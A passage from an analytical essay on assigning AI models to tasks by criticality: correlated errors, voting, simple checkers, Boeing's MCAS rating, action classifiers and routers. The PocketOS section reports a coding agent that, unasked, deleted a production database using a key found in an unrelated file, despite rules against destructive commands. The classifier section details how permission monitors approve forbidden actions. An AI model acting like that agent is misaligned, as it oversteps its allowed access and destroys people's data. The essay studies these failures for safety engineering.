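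Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, in which case the company would notice the disagreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often such models agree. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would have given 33%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, the weak pair's undetected failures would fall from 4.6% to 2.8% if the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and to 4.0% if they did so 87% of the time. Both rates are still higher than the strong model's 2%.

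Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that pairs of accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong. Still, a company that upgrades both models in a pair should not expect joint failures to fall as fast as they would if the models failed independently. If each model failed on 2% of tasks, independent models would fail together on 0.04% of tasks, but models whose failures had a correlation of 0.4 would fail together on 0.82%.

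Buying the two models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the company would learn more from testing particular pairs than from knowing who made them.

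Asking one model several times is cheaper but less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These are old models, and Ding found that consistency did predict correctness to some extent, but it is still a poor reason to release a payment change.

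The company can measure the correlation between the models' errors on its own work. It could run both weak models on 500 past payment tasks with known answers and count the joint failures. It would expect about five if the errors were independent and about 23 if the correlation were 0.4, a difference large enough to detect. Distinguishing a joint failure rate of 1% from one of 2% would take more tasks.

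If the company doesn't know the correct answers, it can use a check that Gorbett and colleagues propose. The company asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this refund exceeds the charge" and "this refund does not exceed the charge". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept both claims, they are wrong about the same one. The check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

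### Voting with more models

If two weak models are not enough, the company could use more. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that divides a job into small actions and has five cheap models do each one. The system groups answers that have the same meaning and picks the answer with the largest group. If the vote is too close, it asks more models, up to 13. The paper reports that this cut errors from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million and cut costs by 80%.

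Their calculation starts with n models that each fail with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the models are wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs over every number of wrong models that makes a majority, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. With p = 5%, the result is 0.116% for five models and about one in a million for 13.

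Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that models which fail seldom give the same wrong answer. The measurements above contradict both assumptions for the tasks they covered. Small, well-defined actions may be better suited to voting, and Patel and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.08 between models from different families. But even that would be far too high. They give a second formula for correlated errors, which treats the models as sharing one outcome with probability ρ and as independent otherwise:

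P(majority wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P(majority wrong if independent) + ρ × p

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, 13 models would be wrong on about 0.4% of actions, or 4,000 per million, which is more than a thousand times the reported rate. Solving Patel and colleagues' formula for 13 models gives a correlation limit of about 0.00005, whereas they conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

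The reported results are also surprisingly close to what independent errors would produce. The error rate for five models is 0.11%, whereas a correlation of 0.08 should have raised it to about 0.5%. Extra votes cannot remove the worst errors, because the system requests them only when the first five models are divided and accepts any wrong answer that four or five of them share. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share.

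By the same formula, a vote among five of the company's weak models would fail on 0.9% of payment tasks if their errors were independent, and on 4.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, adding more models would hardly help, because the failure rate could not fall below 0.4 × 10%, or 4%.

Kohli expresses this limit as a number of effective votes. For k models with an average correlation φ, it is

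k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more such models could never raise that above 2.6. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. The Colombian law study found the same pattern with 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

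A vote also cannot choose an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put the shared failures at only about 2.3%, so pairwise correlation can make a large panel look safer than it is. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but Chen found a similar rate, 7.9%, on coding problems.

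### The checker takes the higher level

The company could instead have one model do the work and another component check it. If both were models of the same kind, they would again share errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The verifiers in TeamBench approved about half of the faulty work they checked, which is another reason not to rely on a cheap reviewer.

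*ASILデコンポジション (2)*, a safety engineer's blog post (sakurai, 2018), describes a car whose main controller must not switch on a certain function while the car is moving. If the controller sends the signal anyway, a simple circuit blocks it. Decomposition assigns D(D) to the circuit and QM(D) to the controller's software. A monitor that is the last protection against a failure therefore has the same criticality as the function it guards.

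Splitting level D into D(D) for the checker and QM(D) for the AI model is also the only option that requires no more than ordinary quality control for the model. The Delegation Risk Framework suggests level B for a trained model and level B for a set of rules that checks it. But engineers would then have to show that the model meets level B, and the usual methods for doing so do not work well on trained models. With D(D) and QM(D), they only have to show that the checker meets level D, and they can keep the checker simple. Simplex relies on the same idea, with a verified controller that can take over from a complex one.

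For the payment system, a conventional program could do this by refusing any charge that did not match an unpaid order, whichever model had written the payment code. The company would have to build and test that program to the same standard as the payment system, and no agent should be able to change it.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Another advantage of a simple checker is that engineers can estimate its value without measuring a correlation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. For B, engineers estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning it would fail on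 at least some input.

The system fails only when both channels fail. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that B fails every time A does, and the system then fails as often as A. So:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The formula has no correlation term because whether B is perfect does not depend on the input, so a difficult input cannot make B less likely to be perfect. The failure rates of two ordinary channels, by contrast, cannot simply be multiplied, because the channels tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

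In the company's case, A is the code that decides what to charge, and B is the program that compares each charge with an order. Suppose A would charge the wrong amount on 10% of orders, an unrealistically high rate, and the company is 99% sure that B is perfect. The chance that a wrong charge gets through is then at most 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. To do as well, two weak models would have to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

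The 99% figure needs justification. For a short program, engineers might prove that it matches its specification or test every case it distinguishes. Nobody can do either for a language model, so a model cannot be channel B, however well it scores. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, confines the original bound to channels simple enough to be possibly perfect, and studies channels that are "quasi-perfect".

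The bound also applies only when both probabilities are known. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) examines how to reason conservatively about such a system. If the company is unsure of both numbers for the same reason, multiplying its best guesses will understate the risk. For example, the engineers may have misread the refund rules and built the same mistake into both the checker and the agent's instructions. It therefore also matters whether the reasons for doubting each channel are independent.

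### Tasks that have a simple checker

Such a checker is possible when a right answer is much easier to recognise than to produce, and when the system can safely reject a wrong one. Checking each result is usually easier than checking the program that produced it. Proving that the whole payment system charges correctly would be very hard, but comparing one charge with one order takes a few lines of code.

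| Task | Simple check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a card | The charge matches an unpaid order | A wrong price in the order |
| Issuing a refund | Total refunds do not exceed the charge | A refund to someone who was not owed one |
| Copying a drug dose | The copy matches the prescription | A mistake in the prescription |
| Counting failed refunds in a log | The count matches the log entries | Failures that the system never logged |
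| Diagnosing a rare payment bug | None | |
| Choosing a design for a new payment system | None | |

Even a perfect checker protects only against the failures it is designed to detect. Suppose wrong charges make up 70% of the harmful mistakes in the company's payment changes, and the rest are mistakes the checker cannot detect, such as lost receipts or leaked customer data. If the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, it lowers the weak model's failure rate from 10% to at most 3.07%, which is still worse than the strong model's 2% without a checker. With the checker, the strong model's rate falls to about 0.6%. The checker would have to cover about 81% of the harmful mistakes for the weak model to match the unchecked strong one.

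With these numbers, the company should add the checker and keep the strong model. For a task like copying a dose, where comparison with the original catches nearly every copying error, the company could use the weak model and spend the money it saves on testing the comparison.

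## When a task is given the wrong criticality level

The company built a checker for its charges because it knew that a wrong charge does serious harm. Assigning models by criticality assumes first that people can know a task's consequences in this way before they assign it. Aircraft engineers study such consequences for years and have still sometimes misjudged them badly. A company that labels thousands of AI tasks from one-line descriptions will probably make such mistakes more often.

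A level that is too high wastes money, and one that is too low leaves dangerous work without enough assurance. A task may be rated too low for several reasons. The company's engineers may miss a scenario, such as a refund email that contains another customer's bank details. They may not know about a dependency, such as a finance team that copies figures from the log summaries into its accounts. A task's use may change after they rate it, as when a script written for dummy accounts starts to run on live ones. The person who assigns the level may also gain from a low one, since a team that pays for its own strong-model calls and must wait for a review of every critical change saves time and money by calling a change routine.

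### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had rated that failure as much less dangerous than it proved to be.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the air.

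According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabilizer to the limit of its authority without good reason. Boeing rated this hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on the aviation scale and corresponds to level C in DO-178C.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would notice the movement at once, correct it without exceptional skill and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing tested the assumptions by having pilots in a simulator respond to the stabilizer moving as MCAS would move it.

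The tests didn't simulate the cause of the movement. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and also set off other warnings. The control column shook, as it does before a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The pilots had to interpret several warnings at once while the nose kept dropping. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

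A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the stabilizer's electric motor after several MCAS movements and landed safely. Boeing's assumption was therefore reasonable for some crews, but the rating was safe only if the assumption held for nearly all of them.

Boeing also revised MCAS during development, deciding in March 2016 to use it to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so MCAS needed more authority. Boeing reassessed the hazard, having pilots try the revised function in a simulator, and kept the rating at major.

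Because of that rating, Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the design after the crashes, it listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

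There is also some evidence of an incentive to assign low ratings. Good Morning America quotes House investigators as finding that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny and increased pilot training requirement". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* has a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". But the committee's majority staff wrote that report, and the NTSB was less damning, concluding that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots.

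The two explanations call for different remedies. More realistic tests would correct an honest mistake about pilots, but they would do little about a manufacturer that wants a low rating. Someone with nothing to gain from a low rating has to assign the level instead. For example, the software company could pay for strong-model calls from a central budget and have its security team rate the payment work.

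### Disagreement between analysts

Even analysts with no stake in the result can reach different levels, because small differences in judgement add up. Under ISO 26262, one analyst might rate a failure S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. A colleague who rates each factor one step lower would get ASIL A. In Becker and colleagues' lane-centering example, one assumption about whether the driver was paying attention moved a hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D.

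Engineers also differ in how they divide a criticality level between components. Software that Azevedo and colleagues built for this step found 125 possible allocations for a simplified model of the brakes on one wheel, with only two hazards. Two engineers could choose different allocations from that list and both follow the standard, but if they disagree about whether a failure could kill someone, at least one of them is wrong.

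The company could have two people separately rate the criticality of a sample of its tasks. If they disagree about one critical task in five, the company can't trust a sorter trained on either person's labels to find 95% of critical tasks. Agreement would be less informative, since both people may have missed the same dependency.

### A routine task and a production database

The mismatched credentials and deleted database mentioned in *How a weaker model's failure reaches critical work* belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

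1. An AI coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It found that its credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the key to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

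The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups also appeared to be gone. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours.

PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the rest, according to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys did exist but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS did not know it was storing a key that could delete its database.

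The agent was already running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane describes as the most capable and expensive model available, so a stronger model was not the missing safeguard. PocketOS had also given it explicit safety rules, and the agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the command it sent.

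Rahman and colleagues call the incident an orchestration failure, in which an understandable action combined with broad authority and weak confirmation. The task's purpose justified a low criticality level, since a developer normally loses about an hour to a mistake in staging, but the agent's access made the task one of the most dangerous in the company.

### Rating a task by what the agent can reach

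The company should therefore rate a task by what the agent can affect as well as by what the task is for:

level of a task = the higher of the level of its purpose and the level of the most critical thing the agent can change unchecked

This makes the first premise easier to satisfy. Nobody can foresee everything an agent might do when told to "fix the staging login", but the company can list the agent's keys and tools before the task begins. The list has to include every key the agent could find, because PocketOS's agent did the damage with a key it was never given. The list also has to show what each key allows, which may be much more than its owner intended.

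By this rule, an agent that writes commit messages on a computer with access to the live payment database is doing critical work. If all the company's agents run on that computer, every task gets the same high level, and the levels no longer help decide which model to assign to which task. That is a good reason to reduce the agents' access before rating their tasks.

A list of permissions does not show what a particular command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for removing old build files and recompiling a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it removes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. Anyone who judges the command by its text will give both cases the same rating.

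Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sandbox first, records its effects and asks a language model whether they fit the user's request. If they don't, the system restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Their system blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

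The system cannot undo actions outside the sandbox, so it blocks network access and reports attempted connections. That would have stopped the command to Railway, but it would also stop an agent from doing legitimate work on a remote service. Each command also has to wait for a model's approval, a delay the company may accept for payment work but not for every search of its code.

### How often classifiers misjudge an action

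Coding agents increasingly use a classifier to decide whether each action may go ahead, as in Claude Code's auto mode. This is easier than sorting tasks in advance, because the classifier has access to the command the agent is about to run. A program that sorts tasks in advance would therefore probably have a higher error rate than these classifiers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on an agent's actions. A fast filter reviews the user's messages and the agent's actions, and flags anything doubtful. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to block them. The check is meant to block behaviour such as searching for other keys after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

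| Test | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, actions from Anthropic's own sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, simulated theft of data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not given |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands also shown to people | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, ambiguous requests | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
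| Qwen Code, ambiguous requests | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

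People did far worse in the third test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Based on the published counts, the testers and auto mode made the same decision on only 23% of the commands, close to the roughly 22% expected if their decisions were unrelated.

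The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Fatigue also lowered their rejection rate for dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Having an engineer approve every action is therefore a poor safeguard. Engineers may do better with fewer, larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

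The last three rows come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark whose requests deliberately leave out some limits. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files must stay. None of the three classifiers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The classifiers were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 Claude Code actions three times, the classifier wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

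Using a stronger model as the classifier did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The missing information mattered much more. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule prohibiting the action was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, the classifiers approved 8% to 26% of forbidden actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones. The agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence. These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct,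 whereas sentences written by a company would sometimes leave something out.

Even with the limits stated, Codex still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because they seemed small or reversible. This weakness resembles the mistake at PocketOS. A classifier that approves such actions when it rates them low-risk relies on its own estimate of the risk, and that estimate is wrong when a volume that looks like staging holds production data.

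### What a sorting error costs

Suppose the company has 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are critical. A failure costs $10,000 on a critical task and $1 on any other. As before, the weak model costs $0.01 a task and fails on 10% of tasks, and the strong model costs $0.50 and fails on 2%. If the strong model does everything, the expected cost is

100 × ($0.50 + 0.02 × $10,000) + 9,900 × ($0.50 + 0.02 × $1) = $25,198

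The company instead installs a sorter that recognises 90% of the critical tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Tasks | Number | Model | Expected cost per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, recognised | 90 | Strong | $200.50 | $18,045 |
| Critical, missed | 10 | Weak | $1,000.01 | $10,000 |
| Ordinary, wrongly flagged | 495 | Strong | $0.52 | $257 |
| Ordinary, correctly sorted | 9,405 | Weak | $0.11 | $1,035 |
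| All | 10,000 | | | $29,337 |

Using the sorter costs the company about $4,140 more than using the strong model for every task. The sorter saves 41 cents on each of 9,405 ordinary tasks, or $3,856 in total, but each critical task it misses costs an extra $799.51. The savings cover only 4.8 misses, so the sorter has to recognise about 95% of critical tasks to break even.

That threshold depends heavily on how common critical tasks are. If c is their share of all tasks and f is the share of ordinary tasks that the sorter wrongly flags, then

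highest acceptable miss rate = (1 − c) × (1 − f) × $0.41 / (c × $799.51)

| Critical tasks in 10,000 | Result of the 90% sorter, compared with the strong model throughout | Recognition needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Saves $3,092 | 51% |
| 50 | Costs $122 more | 90.3% |
| 100 | Costs $4,139 more | 95.2% |
| 500 | Costs $36,275 more | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | Costs $76,446 more | 99.6% |

Sorting works best when critical tasks are rare, but then the company has few examples to test the sorter on. If ten in every 10,000 tasks are critical, the company would have to label about 100,000 tasks to find 100 critical ones.

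Missing a critical task costs as much as wrongly flagging about 1,950 ordinary ones, so the sorter should choose the strong model whenever the estimated chance that a task is critical is more than about 1 in 2,000. The fast filter in Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process missed 17% and flagged 0.4%. The full process is better for developers, who dislike interruptions. But a sorter with its error rates would cost the company about $9,550 more than using the strong model throughout, compared with about $1,560 more for a sorter with the filter's error rates. A sorter that flagged half of all ordinary tasks and missed only 1% of critical ones would save $1,230.

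The result reverses on long jobs, where the gap in running costs is wider. If a task costs $1 on the weak model and $20 on the strong one, using the strong model throughout costs $220,198, compared with $110,990 for the weak model alone and $50,065 with the 90% sorter. In that case, the company can't economically avoid sorting errors by using the strong model for everything.

These figures assume that the sorter misses critical tasks at random. It is more likely to miss those that look harmless, and reviewers will probably check them less closely. The actual harm from a miss may therefore be greater than the average.

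### Comparing the remedies

A high default means the strong model gets every task unless someone has shown the task to be harmless. Suppose the company lists a few kinds of work, such as commit messages, that cover 5,940 of the 9,900 ordinary tasks, and the list includes one critical task by mistake. The company saves $2,435 on the ordinary tasks and loses $800 on the critical one, for a gain of about $1,640. With the 90% sorter, it loses $4,140. A short list is also easier for people to check than a classifier's decisions. But a high default would not have helped PocketOS, which was already using a top model, and on long jobs the company would pay $20 for every task that nobody had listed.

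Re-rating is for levels that were right when assigned but may no longer be. The company should review a task's level when its agent gets a new key or tool, when someone new starts to rely on its output, or when engineers stop reading its work. A program can detect a new key or tool by comparing the agent's current permissions with those on record. This check would have missed the key at PocketOS, because the record would have read "web domains". Even when a change prompts a review, the level may stay wrong. Boeing reassessed MCAS on the 737 MAX after changing it, but kept the same assumptions about pilots and reached the same rating. A reviewer should therefore ask what the earlier rating assumed and whether the change has made those assumptions less safe.

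Of the three remedies, only limits on reach reduce the harm from a wrong level. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, so that customers can undo it. If a similar delay lowered the cost of a critical failure from $10,000 to $1,000, a missed task would cost the company only $79.51 extra. The 90% sorter would then save about $3,060 compared with using the strong model throughout, and a sorter that recognised barely half of the critical tasks would break even. A delay would not help with leaked card numbers, because nobody can take them back.

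Separating test systems from live ones is another such limit. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases after its coding agent deleted a customer's live data in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). For the software company, this would also reduce the number of critical tasks, since an agent without access to live payments can't turn a routine job into a critical one.

Narrower access can make agents less useful, but not always. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, tested agents in simulations of a data centre's liquid cooling and of a power grid. They gave each agent only the information and tools that its type of task usually needs. An agent got everything else only if it failed a check of its own work. In liquid cooling, these agents had an accuracy of 0.715, compared with 0.652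 for agents with full access. In the power grid, agents with full access were the most accurate.

The company should be careful about copying the second part of that method. The agent at PocketOS did its damage just after something had gone wrong, which is when an automatic rule of this kind would have given it more access. It would be safer to give an agent that runs into problems more read access, and to have an engineer approve any new permission to change or delete things.

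## What routers and cascades sort by, and how well

The sorter in the previous section was meant to recognise critical tasks. Most automatic sorters instead estimate which models will get a task right, and send it to a cheap one if it looks easy. The practice's fourth premise is that the saving exceeds the losses that sorting adds. Whether that holds therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are, and on what happens to easy-looking tasks where a mistake would do serious harm.

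### How a router learns to choose

Much of the research goes back to two systems, the cascade FrugalGPT (2023) and the router RouteLLM (2024). *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) reports that FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best single model, and that RouteLLM cut them by more than half.

Building a router usually takes three steps:

1. Developers run every available model on thousands of questions with known answers, and record which models were right and what each answer cost.
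2. They train a program to predict, from a question's text, the chance that each model will answer correctly.
3. When a new question arrives, the router deducts something for cost from each model's predicted chance and picks the model with the best result.

The prediction can be simple. A nearest-neighbour router finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Other routers estimate difficulty from features such as a question's length or its rare words.

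RouteLLM learns from people's preferences instead. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As Moslem and Kelleher explain, RouteLLM uses these votes to predict how likely the strong model's answer is to beat the weak model's. It calls the strong model if that probability is high enough. But people vote for the answer they like, and someone comparing two explanations of a refund bug may prefer the clearer one to the correct one.

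### How a cascade decides to escalate

A cascade waits for the weak model's answer and scores it. FrugalGPT uses a separate small language model for this. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) take the score from the answering model itself. For a multiple-choice question, they use the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For other questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "yes". They then adjust the scores to match how often the model was right on about 300 training examples. If the adjusted score is above a cut-off, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise it calls the next model.

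This method fails when a wrong answer gets a high score, because the cascade returns that answer without sending the task to the strong model. Suppose the company's weak model mistakes cents for dollars when it fixes the refund code. If the cascade uses the same model to check the fix, it will probably repeat the mistake and report high confidence. A better strong model would not help with such errors. A higher cut-off would catch some of them, but the company would also pay for the strong model on many tasks that the weak one had done correctly.

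### Adding a price of error

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a router's choice as a score for each model:

score = (1 − λ) × chance of a correct answer − λ × cost

The operator sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on cost. Dividing the formula by λ shows that (1 − λ) / λ acts as the price of error. In dollars, the router should pick the strong model if

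strong model's chance of success − weak model's chance > difference in running cost / price of error

A cascade has already paid for the weak model's answer when it makes its decision, so it should keep that answer if

chance that the weak answer is right > strong model's chance of success − strong model's cost / price of error

The table applies both rules to the company's two models, which cost $0.01 and $0.50 a task. It optimistically assumes that the strong model succeeds 98% of the time even on tasks the cascade passes to it.

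| Price of error | Router picks the strong model if its chance of success is higher by more than | Cascade keeps the weak answer if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 49 points | 48% |
| $10 | 4.9 points | 93% |
| $100 | 0.49 points | 97.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.049 points | 97.95% |

If the company uses one value of λ for every request, it puts the same price on every mistake. Suppose it chooses $1 a mistake, which suits commit messages. For a payment fix, the router correctly predicts that the weak model has a 90% chance of success and the strong one 98%. The gap of eight points is far below the 49 needed to choose the strong model at that price, so the router sends the fix to the wrong model despite its accurate prediction. At $1,000 a mistake, the same prediction would send the fix to the strong model. Copying a drug dose is easy but dangerous, so it also needs a high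 price per mistake.

Setting a separate price per mistake for each kind of task would achieve this, but it would leave the router little to do on critical work. At $1,000 a mistake, the router should choose the weak model only if the strong one would prevent fewer than about one failure in 2,000 tasks. Routers cannot predict success nearly that precisely. The company would do better to send all its payment work to the strong model and use a router, if at all, for the rest.

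Even a perfect router would save only a limited amount. Suppose both models fail on 2% of tasks, and the weak model fails on another 8% that the strong one gets right. A perfect router would use the strong model only for that 8%. At $10 a mistake, this would save 45 cents a task compared with using the strong model throughout, and one extra failure in 22 tasks would cancel the saving. At $1,000 a mistake, the saving would still be 45 cents, but one extra failure in about 2,200 tasks would cancel it. If mistakes in commit messages cost $1 each, the company would otherwise use the weak model for all of them, and a perfect router would save only four cents a task. A router is therefore most useful for work of moderate importance.

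Published tests mostly cover mistakes that cost much less than those in the payment system. When Lu and colleagues took cost into account, they used values of λ from 0.2 to 0.9. If the strong model's 50 cents counted as one unit of cost, these values would correspond to prices of error from $2 down to about six cents.

The best router also depends on how much weight cost is given. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, ranked 11 methods at several weightings of quality and cost. One of them, RouterDC, came first on general tasks when only quality counted and tenth when cost counted most.

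### Comparisons with a single model

A router has to do better than one good model used for everything. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods using roughly 400,000 recorded answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. To study savings, they used 13 leading models with widely varying prices and compared each router with GPT-5, the model with the highest average accuracy.

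The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did not beat GPT-5, and FrugalGPT's method did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. It chose from a larger set of models, which Li and colleagues could not change, so its result depends on those models as well as on its routing.

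A 31.7% saving would be worth about $158 a day to the company if it now used the strong model for all 1,000 of its tasks. But a router could match the strong model's average accuracy and still make more mistakes on payments, and one extra payment failure a week would cancel nearly all of the saving.

The routers' gains seem to come mostly from recognising a question's subject. In a second test, with 20 small models, the leading methods did about as well as a rule that picked the best model for each dataset. They did badly on questions that at most three of the 20 models got right. Two leading methods, Avengers and EmbedLLM, answered fewer than a quarter of those correctly.

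Lu and colleagues found the same limit with 21 methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best method. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an "oracle" that picks a correct model whenever there is one.

No real router could match the oracle, because the oracle depends on knowing the answers in advance. It also gets credit for a model's lucky guesses. To check how much luck mattered, Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on one benchmark's questions and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were correct. About 93% of the gap remained.

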